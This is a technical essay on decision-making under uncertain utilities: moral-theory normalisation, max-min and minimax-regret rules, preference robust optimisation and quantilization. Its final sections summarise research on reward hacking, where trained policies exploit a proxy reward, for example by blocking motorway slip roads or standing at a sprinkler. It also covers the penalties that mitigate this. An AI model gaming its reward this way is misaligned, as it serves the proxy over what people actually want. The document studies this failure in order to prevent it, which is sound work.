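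The result depends on how one measures distance. Using the largest difference on any single option gives Lockhart's rule again, because that distance is half the range. Summing the absolute differences gives a third rule, which equalises the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

The second argument treats a theory's probability as votes. Suppose we know nothing about how the rest of the probability is divided, and we add a tiny amount to one theory. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference between them under that theory. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the rule should equalise the average absolute difference between options. But some reversals matter more than others, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate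 by contrasting a decision about a pinprick with one about a million deaths. Weighting each reversal by its importance under the theory multiplies by the same difference again, so the rule should instead equalise the average squared difference. Over all pairs of options, this is proportional to the variance.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the prior over rival theories is smooth and treats all options symmetrically, and that each option's availability is independent of the others'. It also requires the same unit to be used for making decisions and measuring influence.

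Both arguments are useful for ruling out rules that treat mirror images differently. They are less decisive in favour of variance, because to reach it, one also requires choosing a distance and the other a measure of influence.

Giving theories equal influence also needs a justification. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare. The principle makes more sense for the hospital choosing one treatment for many patients, because each patient could complain of having too little influence. For the unconscious patient, only one utility is right, and nobody is wronged if the others have little effect. Equal variance could still serve there as a convention when better information is lacking.

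### Normalising one decision at a time

Lockhart's rule uses only the options available in the current decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind, including equal variance, can produce cycles. Their example has three theories and three options, labelled X, Y and Z here.

| Theory | Probability | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
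| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalising preserves only which one each theory ranks higher. Between X and Y, theories R and T favour Y, with a total probability of 0.7. Between Y and Z, theories R and S favour Z, with 0.7. Between Z and X, theories S and T favour X, with 0.6. The person therefore chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is a cycle. If the numbers in the table were on one fixed scale, the expected values would be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and there would be no cycle.

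Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour normalising across all the decisions a person might face. This also allows a choice about lying to have high stakes under one theory and low stakes under another. *Moral Uncertainty*, which has two of the same authors, tentatively favours normalising within each decision instead. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people can rarely tell where an option stands among all possible options, and they doubt that cyclic choices can be exploited to make someone lose money step by step.

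In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) raises an objection that does not depend on cycles. In his example, someone thinks two theories are equally probable and is about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 under whichever theory the argument supports and 1 under the other.

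With two options, equal range and equal variance both amount to following the more probable theory, so she will take the risky option whatever she reads. If the first theory is true, the argument supports it with probability 0.6, and the expected value of her plan under that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The value is also 3.4 under the second theory. Always taking the safe option would have given 4 under either, so she knows from the start that her plan is worse under every theory she takes seriously.

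This case may seem contrived because its stakes depend on which theory the argument supports. Gustafsson therefore gives a longer version in which a separate random event determines the stakes, and the rules still select a plan that is worse under both theories. The objection also applies to following the most probable theory outright. Gustafsson once defended that view but has since abandoned it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

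A fixed exchange rate prevents this. If the argument supports the first theory, the risky option wins only if one unit of the second theory is worth less than half a unit of the first. If it supports the second, that unit must be worth more than two units of the first. No single rate satisfies both conditions. Gustafsson points out that maximising expected value with the same rate throughout always avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary.

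He also considers several ways to defend the rules. She could settle on a plan at the start and stick to it, but then she would have to ignore the moral argument she has just read. She could normalise over all the plans available at the start, but then options she can no longer reach would affect what she ought to do now.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a stronger reply. They would normalise once, using the probabilities a person would give to possible options before having any evidence. These probabilities do not change as she learns, so the exchange rate stays fixed and she avoids the bad sequence. Gustafsson does not deny this, but he finds it implausible that what she ought to do now should depend on the probabilities she started with. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that nobody has justified using them.

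Another way to fix the rate is to suppose that all moral theories measure the same real quantity, as different scales for electric charge do. Gustafsson objects that there would then be two versions of utilitarianism, identical except that everything matters twice as much in one of them. The usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favour either version, so uncertainty about the unit becomes uncertainty about how probable each version is.

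A modeller comparing simplified models can have the same difficulty. If the modeller computes the variance under Q, each action has its own Q and so its own unit. Suppose the square root of the chi-squared divergence is at most e for every action. Then someone who chooses b when a is truly best can lose up to e times the sum of the standard deviations of u under the coarse predictions for a and b. To get a bound of 2e in a single unit, the modeller has to choose one reference distribution for all actions.

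### Choosing the reference distribution

Utilities can also be scaled to have a standard deviation of at most 1 under a reference distribution R. The largest gap is then the square root of the sum of (p − q)²/r over all outcomes, where r is an outcome's probability under R. The proof is the same as before. If R gives A, B and C equal probability, the largest gap is about 0.214, close to the 0.209 under Q. If R gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, it is about 0.617.

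This second reference distribution has almost the same effect as multiplying the third person's utility by 10. She cares only about C, which is now so improbable that her utility has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Dividing by that standard deviation increases her gap from 0.06 to 0.60. Scaling utilities to equal variance removes the effect of the arbitrary unit in which she stated hers, but the choice of R can rescale her utility by an equally large factor.

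The difficulty is worse when a coarse model leaves out a rare outcome. Suppose P gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and Q gives it zero. A utility function that equals a million for that outcome and zero elsewhere has no variance under Q, but its expected value is 1,000 higher under P. Raising the million increases this gap without limit while the variance under Q stays at zero, so the chi-squared divergence is infinite. In total variation, the omission is an error of 0.001.

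The philosophers' reference distribution covers options instead of outcomes, and it depends on how the options are divided. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options in which two theories both have a variance of 54. When they split one option into two morally identical versions, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. They propose giving each option a weight and splitting that weight between its versions, which keeps both variances at 54. Gustafsson replies that if only the available options count, adding a duplicate of one to the available set can still change the variance, even though it should make no moral difference.

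Some utilities are unbounded, so they have no finite range to equalise. Under total utilitarianism, for instance, adding more happy people can always improve a world. Lockhart's rule can't be applied to such a theory across all possible options, and total variation doesn't limit the gap in expected utility between two models.

Scaling utilities to equal variance sometimes works even when they are unbounded. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and the reference distribution gives outcome n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. A utility that values outcome n at n has no upper limit, but its variance is only 2. If the utility instead grows as the nth power of √2, its mean is still finite but its variance is infinite, so it can't be rescaled to match the others. A reference distribution with less probability on the high-numbered outcomes could make that variance finite, so the choice of reference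 also determines which unbounded utilities the class can contain.

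## Protecting the worst-off utility

Once the utilities in a set share a scale, a cautious decision-maker can look for the worst case among them. "Worst case" can mean three things, and two of them can lead to different actions.

### Largest gap, lowest value and largest regret

The largest gap compares two models' predictions for one action. It does not recommend an action.

An action's *lowest expected utility* is the smallest expected value it has under any utility in the set. The *max-min rule* picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

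An action's *regret* under a utility function is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best available action. The *minimax-regret rule* picks the action whose largest regret over the set of utility functions is smallest.

| | First utility | Second utility | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Option b | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The max-min rule picks b because b is worth at least 3, while a may be worth nothing. The minimax-regret rule picks a because choosing a gives up at most 3, if the second utility is right, while choosing b gives up 6 if the first is right.

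The two rules also need different normalisations. The max-min rule needs a common zero point and a common unit, while the minimax-regret rule needs only a common unit. Adding 10 to both values under the second utility changes no regret, but the lowest values become 10 for a and 4 for b, so the max-min rule switches to a. If we instead triple the second utility, the largest regrets become 9 for a and 6 for b, and the minimax-regret rule switches to b.

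Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add an option c, worth 0 under the first utility and 8 under the second. The largest regrets are now 8 for a, 6 for b and 10 for c, so minimizing the largest regret now selects b instead of a, even though c is not selected. The max-min rule selects b with or without c.

Haskell and colleagues avoid needing a common zero in another way. Under each utility, they subtract the value of a fixed benchmark option from each option's value, then score each option by its lowest result. In the original example, if b is the benchmark, b scores 0 and a scores −3. If a is the benchmark, a scores 0 and b scores −6. When the utilities disagree about which of two options is better and one of them is the benchmark, the benchmark always scores higher, so this method favours whatever the decision-maker treats as the status quo.

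### What a distance implies for the other two

If the distance between a detailed and a coarse model is at most e for every action, then each action's lowest expected value across the utility functions also differs by at most e between the models. By the same splitting as before, applying the max-min rule to the coarse model instead of the detailed one lowers the guaranteed expected value by at most 2e.

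Regret is the best action's expected value minus the chosen action's. The largest regret can therefore differ by up to 2e between the models, and choosing an action with the coarse model can increase it by as much as 4e.

In the detailed model, the first action gives the three people who each value a different outcome expected utilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second gives them 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. The max-min rule selects the second action because its lowest expected utility is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the first. The minimax-regret rule selects the first action because its largest regret is 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the second.

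In the coarse model, max-min and minimax regret both pick the first action. A max-min decision-maker who relies on this model gets a guarantee of 0.20 instead of 0.28, a loss of 0.08, which is well within the limit of 0.20. Someone using minimax regret makes the right choice but expects a largest regret of 0.01 when it is actually 0.11.

Even if the coarse model is perfect and e is zero, anyone choosing between options a and b still faces a possible regret of at least 3, because they must make one choice under several conflicting utilities. The distance does not limit this regret, only the harm from using the wrong model.

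### Preference robust optimisation

The max-min rule needs a set of utilities. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) build one from a person's comparisons between lotteries and from conditions on the utility's shape, such as risk aversion. The set contains every utility that satisfies all of these. Their method, called *preference robust optimisation*, then chooses the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

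Suppose an investor must choose between $25,000 for certain, a 60% chance of $50,000, and a 35% chance of $100,000. If a gamble fails, she gets nothing. We set the utility of nothing to 0 and the utility of $100,000 to 1. The utilities of $25,000 and $50,000 are unknown.

If we assume only that more money is never worse, $25,000 and $50,000 could both be worth almost nothing to her. If we also assume she is risk-averse, her utility is *concave*, meaning each extra dollar adds no more than the one before. Then $50,000 must be worth at least 0.5, and $25,000 at least half as much as $50,000.

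Finally, we ask whether she would prefer $50,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $100,000. She takes the $50,000, so its utility is at least 0.8. Concavity then implies that the utility of $25,000 is at least 0.4, although we never asked about that amount.

| What we know | Lowest value of $25,000 for certain | Lowest value of a 60% chance of $50,000 | Lowest value of a 35% chance of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
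| More money is never worse | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| She is also averse to risk | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| She also prefers $50,000 to the 80% chance | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Her answer changes the max-min choice from the 35% chance to the 60% chance, but the best option still differs across the utilities in the set. For example, if $25,000 is worth 0.7 to her and $50,000 is worth 0.9, she should take the certain $25,000.

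With three possible prizes, we can find the worst utility by hand. Larger problems need an algorithm, and the shape conditions affect how hard the computation is. Hu and Mehrotra (2015), in *Robust decision making over a set of random targets or risk-averse utilities*, consider concave utilities, which allow approximate solutions by linear programming. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, do not require concavity, because many people avoid risks with gains but take risks to escape losses. Their version needs mixed-integer programming, which is usually slower.

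Both papers use the fact that an increasing utility scaled from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that its payoff reaches a random target. If $50,000 has utility 0.8, there is an 80% chance that the target is $50,000 or less. So choosing against the worst utility is the same as choosing against the worst distribution of targets.

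### Sets around a nominal utility

A modeller may already have a plausible utility (the *nominal utility*) and want protection against errors in it. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra give the example of an investor whose nominal utility makes losses count twice as much as gains. Their set of possible utilities contains those whose slope stays between two chosen multiples of the nominal slope. With multiples of 0.5 and 2, an extra dollar may matter between half and twice as much as it does under the nominal utility. Answers to questions about gambles can narrow the set further.

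Later papers consider a ball of utilities, all those within a fixed distance of the nominal utility. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, use the Kantorovich (1-Wasserstein) distance. Because scaled utilities have the form of cumulative probabilities, an integral probability metric such as this one can compare two utilities just as it compares two outcome distributions. For utilities of money, the Kantorovich distance is the area between their curves.

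Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, use both pairwise comparisons and balls to define the set of possible utilities for decisions made in several stages. A max-min plan that is best at the start may not be best later, because the worst utility for the remaining decisions may be different. They prove that this does not happen if utilities can depend on past events and the worst utility can be chosen separately for each possible history. They also give an example where the plan changes when utilities cannot depend on past events. Their condition can make the guarantee more pessimistic, however, because it can combine utilities that no single person would hold.

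### Choosing questions to reduce regret

Minimax regret gives a different recommendation for the investor's set. The largest regrets are 0.10 for the certain $25,000, 0.40 for the 60% chance and 0.65 for the 35% chance, so she should take the $25,000. The regret of 0.10 occurs if $25,000 is worth 0.5 and $50,000 is worth 1, and the regret of 0.40 occurs if she gets no extra value from anything above $25,000.

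In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use the largest regret to decide what to ask and when to stop. Their software finds the option whose largest regret is smallest. If that regret is too high, the software asks a question, uses the answer to rule out some utility functions, and calculates again.

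The software could ask the investor whether she prefers $25,000 to a 60% chance of $100,000. If she does, $25,000 is worth at least 0.6, while a 60% chance of $50,000 is worth at most 0.6, so the certain $25,000 is the best option under every remaining utility. If she does not, the largest regret from choosing the certain $25,000 is still 0.10, but the largest regret from choosing the 60% chance of $50,000 falls from 0.40 to 0.12. Someone willing to accept a regret of 0.10 could therefore have chosen the $25,000 without being asked the question.

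Wang and Boutilier had already compared ways of choosing such questions for one user's utility in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. Boutilier and colleagues extended the approach to products with many features. In their car-rental problem, customers can choose from about 62 billion combinations of features. The utility function is a sum of small parts with 435 unknown numbers in total, each with an upper and a lower bound. Finding the minimax-regret car took 15 seconds.

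One strategy always asks about the number with the widest range between its bounds, and the answer halves that range. Asking as many questions as there are unknown numbers is guaranteed to at least halve an upper limit on the regret, but in the car-rental problem, halving it once could take 435 questions. Another strategy asks only about numbers that affect the current recommendation or the rival option against which its regret is largest. This strategy has a weaker guarantee but worked much better in tests.

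Boutilier and colleagues also defend minimax regret against the charge that it is too pessimistic. The answers to a few well-chosen questions often bring the largest regret close to zero, and sometimes prove that the recommended option is the best one. Even before then, the largest regret is an upper limit on the expected loss under any prior over the utilities in the set. Some procurement clients also wanted a guarantee that they were not missing savings, and a low expected loss did not satisfy them.

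This reply depends on users answering correctly. Boutilier and colleagues assume that users answer consistently, and their strategies never include a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. A careless answer can therefore rule out the true utility without anyone noticing, and the regret the software computes may then be too low. Asking some questions twice would catch some of these mistakes but would make the interview longer.

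### Cautious expected utility

Some people also choose as if they were following a worst-case rule. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 95 people chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. More than half took the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

This pair of choices violates expected utility theory. The second choice divides every probability of winning in the first by four, so the independence axiom requires the same ranking in both. Many people seem to put extra value on certainty.

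Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, replace independence with a weaker axiom, *negative certainty independence*. It requires that if someone finds a lottery at least as good as a sure amount, they still do after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Mixing can make the sure amount less attractive relative to the lottery, but never more.

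They prove that preferences over lotteries for money satisfy this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, exactly when the person values every lottery at its lowest *certainty equivalent* over a single set W of utilities. A lottery's certainty equivalent under a utility is the certain amount that is just as good as the lottery. If no utility in W attains the lowest value, the person values the lottery at the greatest lower bound of its certainty equivalents.

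Two utilities are enough to reproduce the experimental pattern, for example −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, where x is the amount of money.

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under the first utility | Certainty equivalent under the second utility | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
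| 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

Each utility on its own satisfies independence. The first favours the $3,000 prize in both choices, and the second favours the $4,000 prize in both. The cautious rule produces the experimental pattern because the worst utility differs between the two choices.

Certainty equivalents also solve the problem of scale, because they are all in dollars. Doubling a utility or adding a constant to it leaves every certainty equivalent unchanged. The method works less well for outcomes such as full, partial and no recovery, which have no natural unit such as dollars.

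An earlier model by Fabio Maccheroni uses the lowest expected utility instead. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that a guaranteed amount can then have several values, one for each utility, so the model cannot explain the special appeal of certainty.

Given her set, the investor takes the 60% chance of $50,000 under the max-min rule but $25,000 for certain under the cautious rule. The certain amount is worth $25,000 whatever her utility, but if her utility rises in a straight line up to $25,000 and is flat above it, the 60% chance is worth only $15,000 and the 35% chance $8,750.

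The rule can also follow from incomplete preferences. Suppose someone prefers one lottery to another only when every utility in a set agrees, but still has to choose when they disagree. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if she follows the principle "when in doubt, go with certainty", the only way to complete her preferences is the cautious rule with the same set.

But we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is unsure of her utility, because someone with complete preferences that satisfy the axiom would choose in the same way. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also note that nobody has tested the axiom fully, although many experiments support the certainty effect behind it. Their later paper, *Caution and reference effects* (2024), connects cautious utility with loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them.

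The theorem describes everyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but none of this shows that people ought to choose this way. A critic can accept the theorem and still think the extra weight on certainty is a mistake.

### When one implausible utility decides

The main objection to worst-case rules is that a single utility can determine the choice, even one that hardly anyone would take seriously. Suppose we add x to the power 0.1 to the two utilities in the last table. The value of the 80% chance of $4,000 falls from $2,904 to about $430. The new utility is so averse to risk that it determines the value of every gamble in the table. The 25% chance of $3,000 now has a higher value than the 20% chance of $4,000, so the set no longer explains the experiment.

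Adding a utility that is less risk-averse than one already in the set has no such effect, because the added utility never gives the lowest certainty equivalent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that if every utility in the set is a power of x with an exponent between 0 and 1, only the most risk-averse one matters, and the rule reduces to expected utility.

The objection also applies to the investor's max-min choice. The certain $25,000 scores only 0.40 because her utility might rise in a straight line to 0.8 at $50,000 and then a quarter as fast. That sharp bend is at exactly the amount we asked about, so it looks like a product of our questions. Economists often use smooth exponential or power utilities instead. Under every risk-averse utility of either kind that fits her answer, the $25,000 is better than the 60% chance of $50,000.

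The usual reply is that an implausible worst utility should not be in the set. We can test whether it is implausible by asking her if she prefers $25,000 to a 50% chance of $100,000. If she does, $25,000 has a utility of at least 0.50, which is more than the 0.48 that the 60% chance guarantees, so the max-min choice becomes the certain $25,000. If she does not, $25,000 has a utility of at most 0.50. None of the exponential or power utilities that fit her first answer gives it a value that low, so neither family describes her preferences, and the max-min choice is still the gamble.

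The reply works well when new evidence rules out the implausible utility, but it is weaker when the modeller excludes that utility by assumption. In *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022) construct a customer with known preferences and fit a power utility to them. The customer prefers the first of two phones, 1.980 to 1.970, but the fitted utility ranks the second higher, 1.724 to 1.723. The phones are almost equally good, so the mistake does this customer little harm, but it shows how a family of utilities chosen for convenience can exclude the correct ranking.

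A ball around a smooth utility excludes only some oddly shaped utilities. For example, if we measure money as a fraction of $100,000, the area between the bent utility and the exponential utility that assigns 0.8 to $50,000 is about 0.056, so a ball of radius 0.05 around the exponential utility excludes the bent one. But the ball still contains utilities with a milder bend that assign less than 0.48 to $25,000, so the max-min rule chooses the gamble even if we also require her first answer to hold.

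Narrowing the set slightly may also improve the guarantee only slightly. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra prove that as a small convex set grows in equal steps towards a larger one that contains it, each step lowers the best guarantee by no more than the step before. Shrinking the large set back therefore improves the guarantee least in the first steps. Well-chosen questions can do better than shrinking the whole set evenly, because they remove the utilities that matter most to the decision.

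If the utility functions in the set represent the values of actual people, a modeller cannot remove one merely because it is unusual. The person who holds those values will live with the result, so leaving that person out needs a moral justification.

When a single utility is unknown, a worst-case rule still gives a barely credible candidate full influence if it is inside the set and none if it is outside. The modeller therefore has to decide whether to include utilities that the evidence makes unlikely but does not rule out.

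The boundary of the protected class matters less when the modeller is only judging a coarse model. An implausible utility in the class can increase the distance and may force the modeller to build a more accurate model, but it does not determine the action. The modeller can therefore test the model against a broad class of utilities and use a narrower set for the decision. The 2e and 4e bounds still hold as long as the broad class contains the narrower set.

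## Sets built around a stated utility

A modeller who starts from a stated utility has to describe how wrong it could be. People usually know more about the size of the error for familiar options than for strange ones, because someone would probably have noticed if a familiar option's score were badly wrong. The modeller can express this with a reference distribution that gives familiar options more probability, and then limit the average error under that distribution instead of the error on each option.

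Suppose a town council scores four plans for its high street at 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the past it has chosen plans of each kind equally often, so the reference distribution gives each a probability of 0.25. The council believes its scores are wrong by at most 0.5 on average. If all of that error fell on one plan, that plan could be worth 2 less than its score, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

If the council picks the top plan, it is guaranteed only 3 − 2 = 1. If it tosses a coin between the best two, it is guaranteed 1.5 on average. The two scores average 2.5, and an error of 2 on either plan lowers that average by only 1, because the council picks that plan half the time.

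### A penalty for departing from the reference distribution

Diffractor's LessWrong post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves a general version of this result. An infrafunction scores a lottery over options by its lowest expected value across a set of utilities.

Let R be the reference distribution and M the lottery the decision-maker uses to choose. An option has probability r under R and m under M. If u is the stated utility and v is another utility, the error is w = v − u. The *p-norm* measures its size:

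‖w‖_p = (the average under R of |w|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the average error, with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, and as p grows without limit it approaches the largest error on any option that R gives positive probability.

Suppose the true utility could be any v whose error has a p-norm of at most e. The theorem gives the lowest expected value of M over this set as

M(u) − e × ‖m/r‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

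The *density ratio* m/r is how many times as often M chooses an option as R does. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The decision-maker gets the stated expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the reference distribution.

This holds because M(v) is M(u) plus the sum of m × w over the options. Multiplying and dividing each term by r turns that sum into the average under R of (m/r) × w. By Hölder's inequality, this average is at most ‖m/r‖_q × ‖w‖_p in absolute value. Since ‖w‖_p is at most e, no utility in the set can lower the expected value by more than e × ‖m/r‖_q.

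One utility in the set lowers it by that much. When p is between 1 and infinity, that utility's error is −e × (m/r)^(q−1) / ‖m/r‖_q^(q−1). This error has size e and is worst on the options that M favours most compared with R. When p = 1, the whole error falls on an option with the highest density ratio m/r. When p is infinite, the error is −e on every option.

### How the shape of the set changes the choice

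With p = 1, the penalty is e times the highest density ratio. If the decision-maker caps this ratio at K, the best lottery chooses the highest-scoring options K times as often as R does, until the probabilities add up to one. This is sampling from the top 1/K of the reference distribution, which is called *quantilization*.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a way to limit an artificial agent whose utility function leaves out things its operators care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Diffractor credits Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with the p = 1 case of the theorem.

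For the council, sampling from the top quarter, half, three quarters or all of the plans guarantees 1, 1.5, 1.33 or 1, respectively. Adding the next plan raises the guarantee only if that plan's score is higher than the current guarantee. Adding the plan worth 2 raises it from 1 to 1.5, but adding the next plan, worth 1, lowers it to 1.33.

When p = 2, the best lottery gives each option a probability proportional to r × (u − b) if its score is above a threshold b, and zero otherwise. When p is infinite, the penalty is e for every lottery over options that R includes, so the decision-maker picks the best of those options. For values of p in between, Diffractor finds that the probability is proportional to r × (u − b)^(p − 1), but says this part of the proof is not fully rigorous.

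| Size of error measured by | Best choice and guarantee if e = 0.5 | Best choice and guarantee if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | Best two plans equally, 1.5 | Best three plans equally, 0.67 |
| Root mean square (p = 2) | Best plan only, 2 | Best plan 69%, second-best 31%, 1.18 |
| Largest (p infinite) | Best plan only, 2.5 | Best plan only, 2 |

For a given e, the p = 1 set is the largest, because the average error is never greater than the root-mean-square error, which is never greater than the largest error. The sets differ most on rare options. If R picks an option with probability r, the stated utility can overvalue it by up to e/r in the p = 1 set, e/√r in the p = 2 set and e in the set that limits the largest error. For an option that R picks once in a million times, these limits are 1,000,000e, 1,000e and e.

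If the council were sure of its scores, it would have no reason to toss a coin. Under a single utility function, a lottery is never better than its best option, so an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove any randomness from its choices. With a set of utility functions, a lottery can guarantee more than any of its options does. Here the top plan guarantees 1 and the second guarantees 0, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an average of 1.5, because the total error is limited and more error in one plan's score leaves less for the other's. Diffractor therefore argues that an agent with such a set has no reason to stop randomising.

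The cap on the density ratio also limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If people would think of an excellent plan once in a million tries, an agent sampling from the top 1% of their plans chooses it at most once in ten thousand.

### Rewards correlated with a proxy

The council had to state a limit on its average error, but it may be easier to say how closely a score tracks what people want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by maximising a reward.

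One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars can help traffic flow. The designer wants shorter journeys but rewards higher average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when the cars drive much as people do. But a policy trained only on speed learns to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars trying to join it wait indefinitely.

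Laidlaw and colleagues call the designer's reward a *proxy* and require only that it correlate positively with the true reward under a reference policy, such as normal driving. They say *reward hacking* occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Each option here is a situation paired with an action. R and M are how often the reference policy and the new policy, respectively, produce each pair, with later steps counting for less.

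Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over every true reward with a given correlation ρ. They use Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward into two parts is shorter. First rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under R. If s is the proxy and t is the true reward, then

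t = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) × z,

where z is unknown but has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with s. Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward. Its average true reward is ρg + √(1 − ρ²) × M(z), so only M(z) is unknown.

Because z has mean 0 under R, M(z) is the average under R of (m/r − 1) × z. The variance of m/r under R is the chi-squared divergence χ², which is also what comes from giving utilities equal variance. The part of m/r that rises and falls with the proxy accounts for g² of this variance, and z is uncorrelated with that part. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the rest shows that M(z) is at least −√(χ² − g²). The lowest average true reward is therefore

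ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is a restricted version of the p = 2 case. The set is centred on ρ times the proxy, and its errors have size √(1 − ρ²) and mean zero, and are uncorrelated with the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a simpler lower bound, which in the same units is

(g − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

If ρ is below 1, this is lower than the exact worst case except when both are zero. The two always have the same sign, and both are positive when g/√χ² is greater than √(1 − ρ²), so they certify an improvement over the reference policy in the same cases. Liu and colleagues' formula estimates the size of the guaranteed improvement more accurately, so using it can lead to a different choice of policy.

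To see the difference, suppose the council's scores for its four plans have a correlation of 0.6 with the plans' true values. The results below are in standard deviations above the average of the four plans.

| Probability of the plans scored 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Gain in score | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.34 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
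| 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0, 0.07, 0.33, 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Always choosing the top plan could leave the council worse off than choosing at random. The third lottery has the best worst case. The fourth is best by the simpler bound, so relying on that bound leads the council to put too much probability on the top plan.

### Which departures to penalise

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, measured between the new model's responses and the old one's. A penalty of strength λ also protects a set of utilities, namely every v for which the average under R of exp((u − v)/λ) is at most 1.

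In that set, the stated utility can overvalue an option with probability r by at most λ × ln(1/r). For a one-in-a-million option this is about 14λ, compared with 1,000e in the p = 2 set. The usual penalty therefore allows for much smaller errors on very rare responses. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' observation that the penalty may still let a model produce nonsense, because it grows slowly as a response becomes less likely under the old model.

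Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that developers should compare the situations a policy reaches, not just its choice of action in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step and still move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties based only on the choice of action fail to guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

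### Results in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on five tasks:

- In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed instead of short journeys.
- In a pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- In the glucose task, the proxy counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health.
- A chatbot's proxy is a small model trained on human preferences, with a larger one standing in for the true reward.
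- A robot waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy gives it a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
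|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone does worse than the reference policy in every task, but adding the chi-squared penalty makes it do better than the reference policy in all of them. The chi-squared penalty helps much more than the usual penalty in the glucose and tomato tasks, but barely more in the chatbot task. These results use the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could choose the strength this way in practice, because the true reward is unknown during training.

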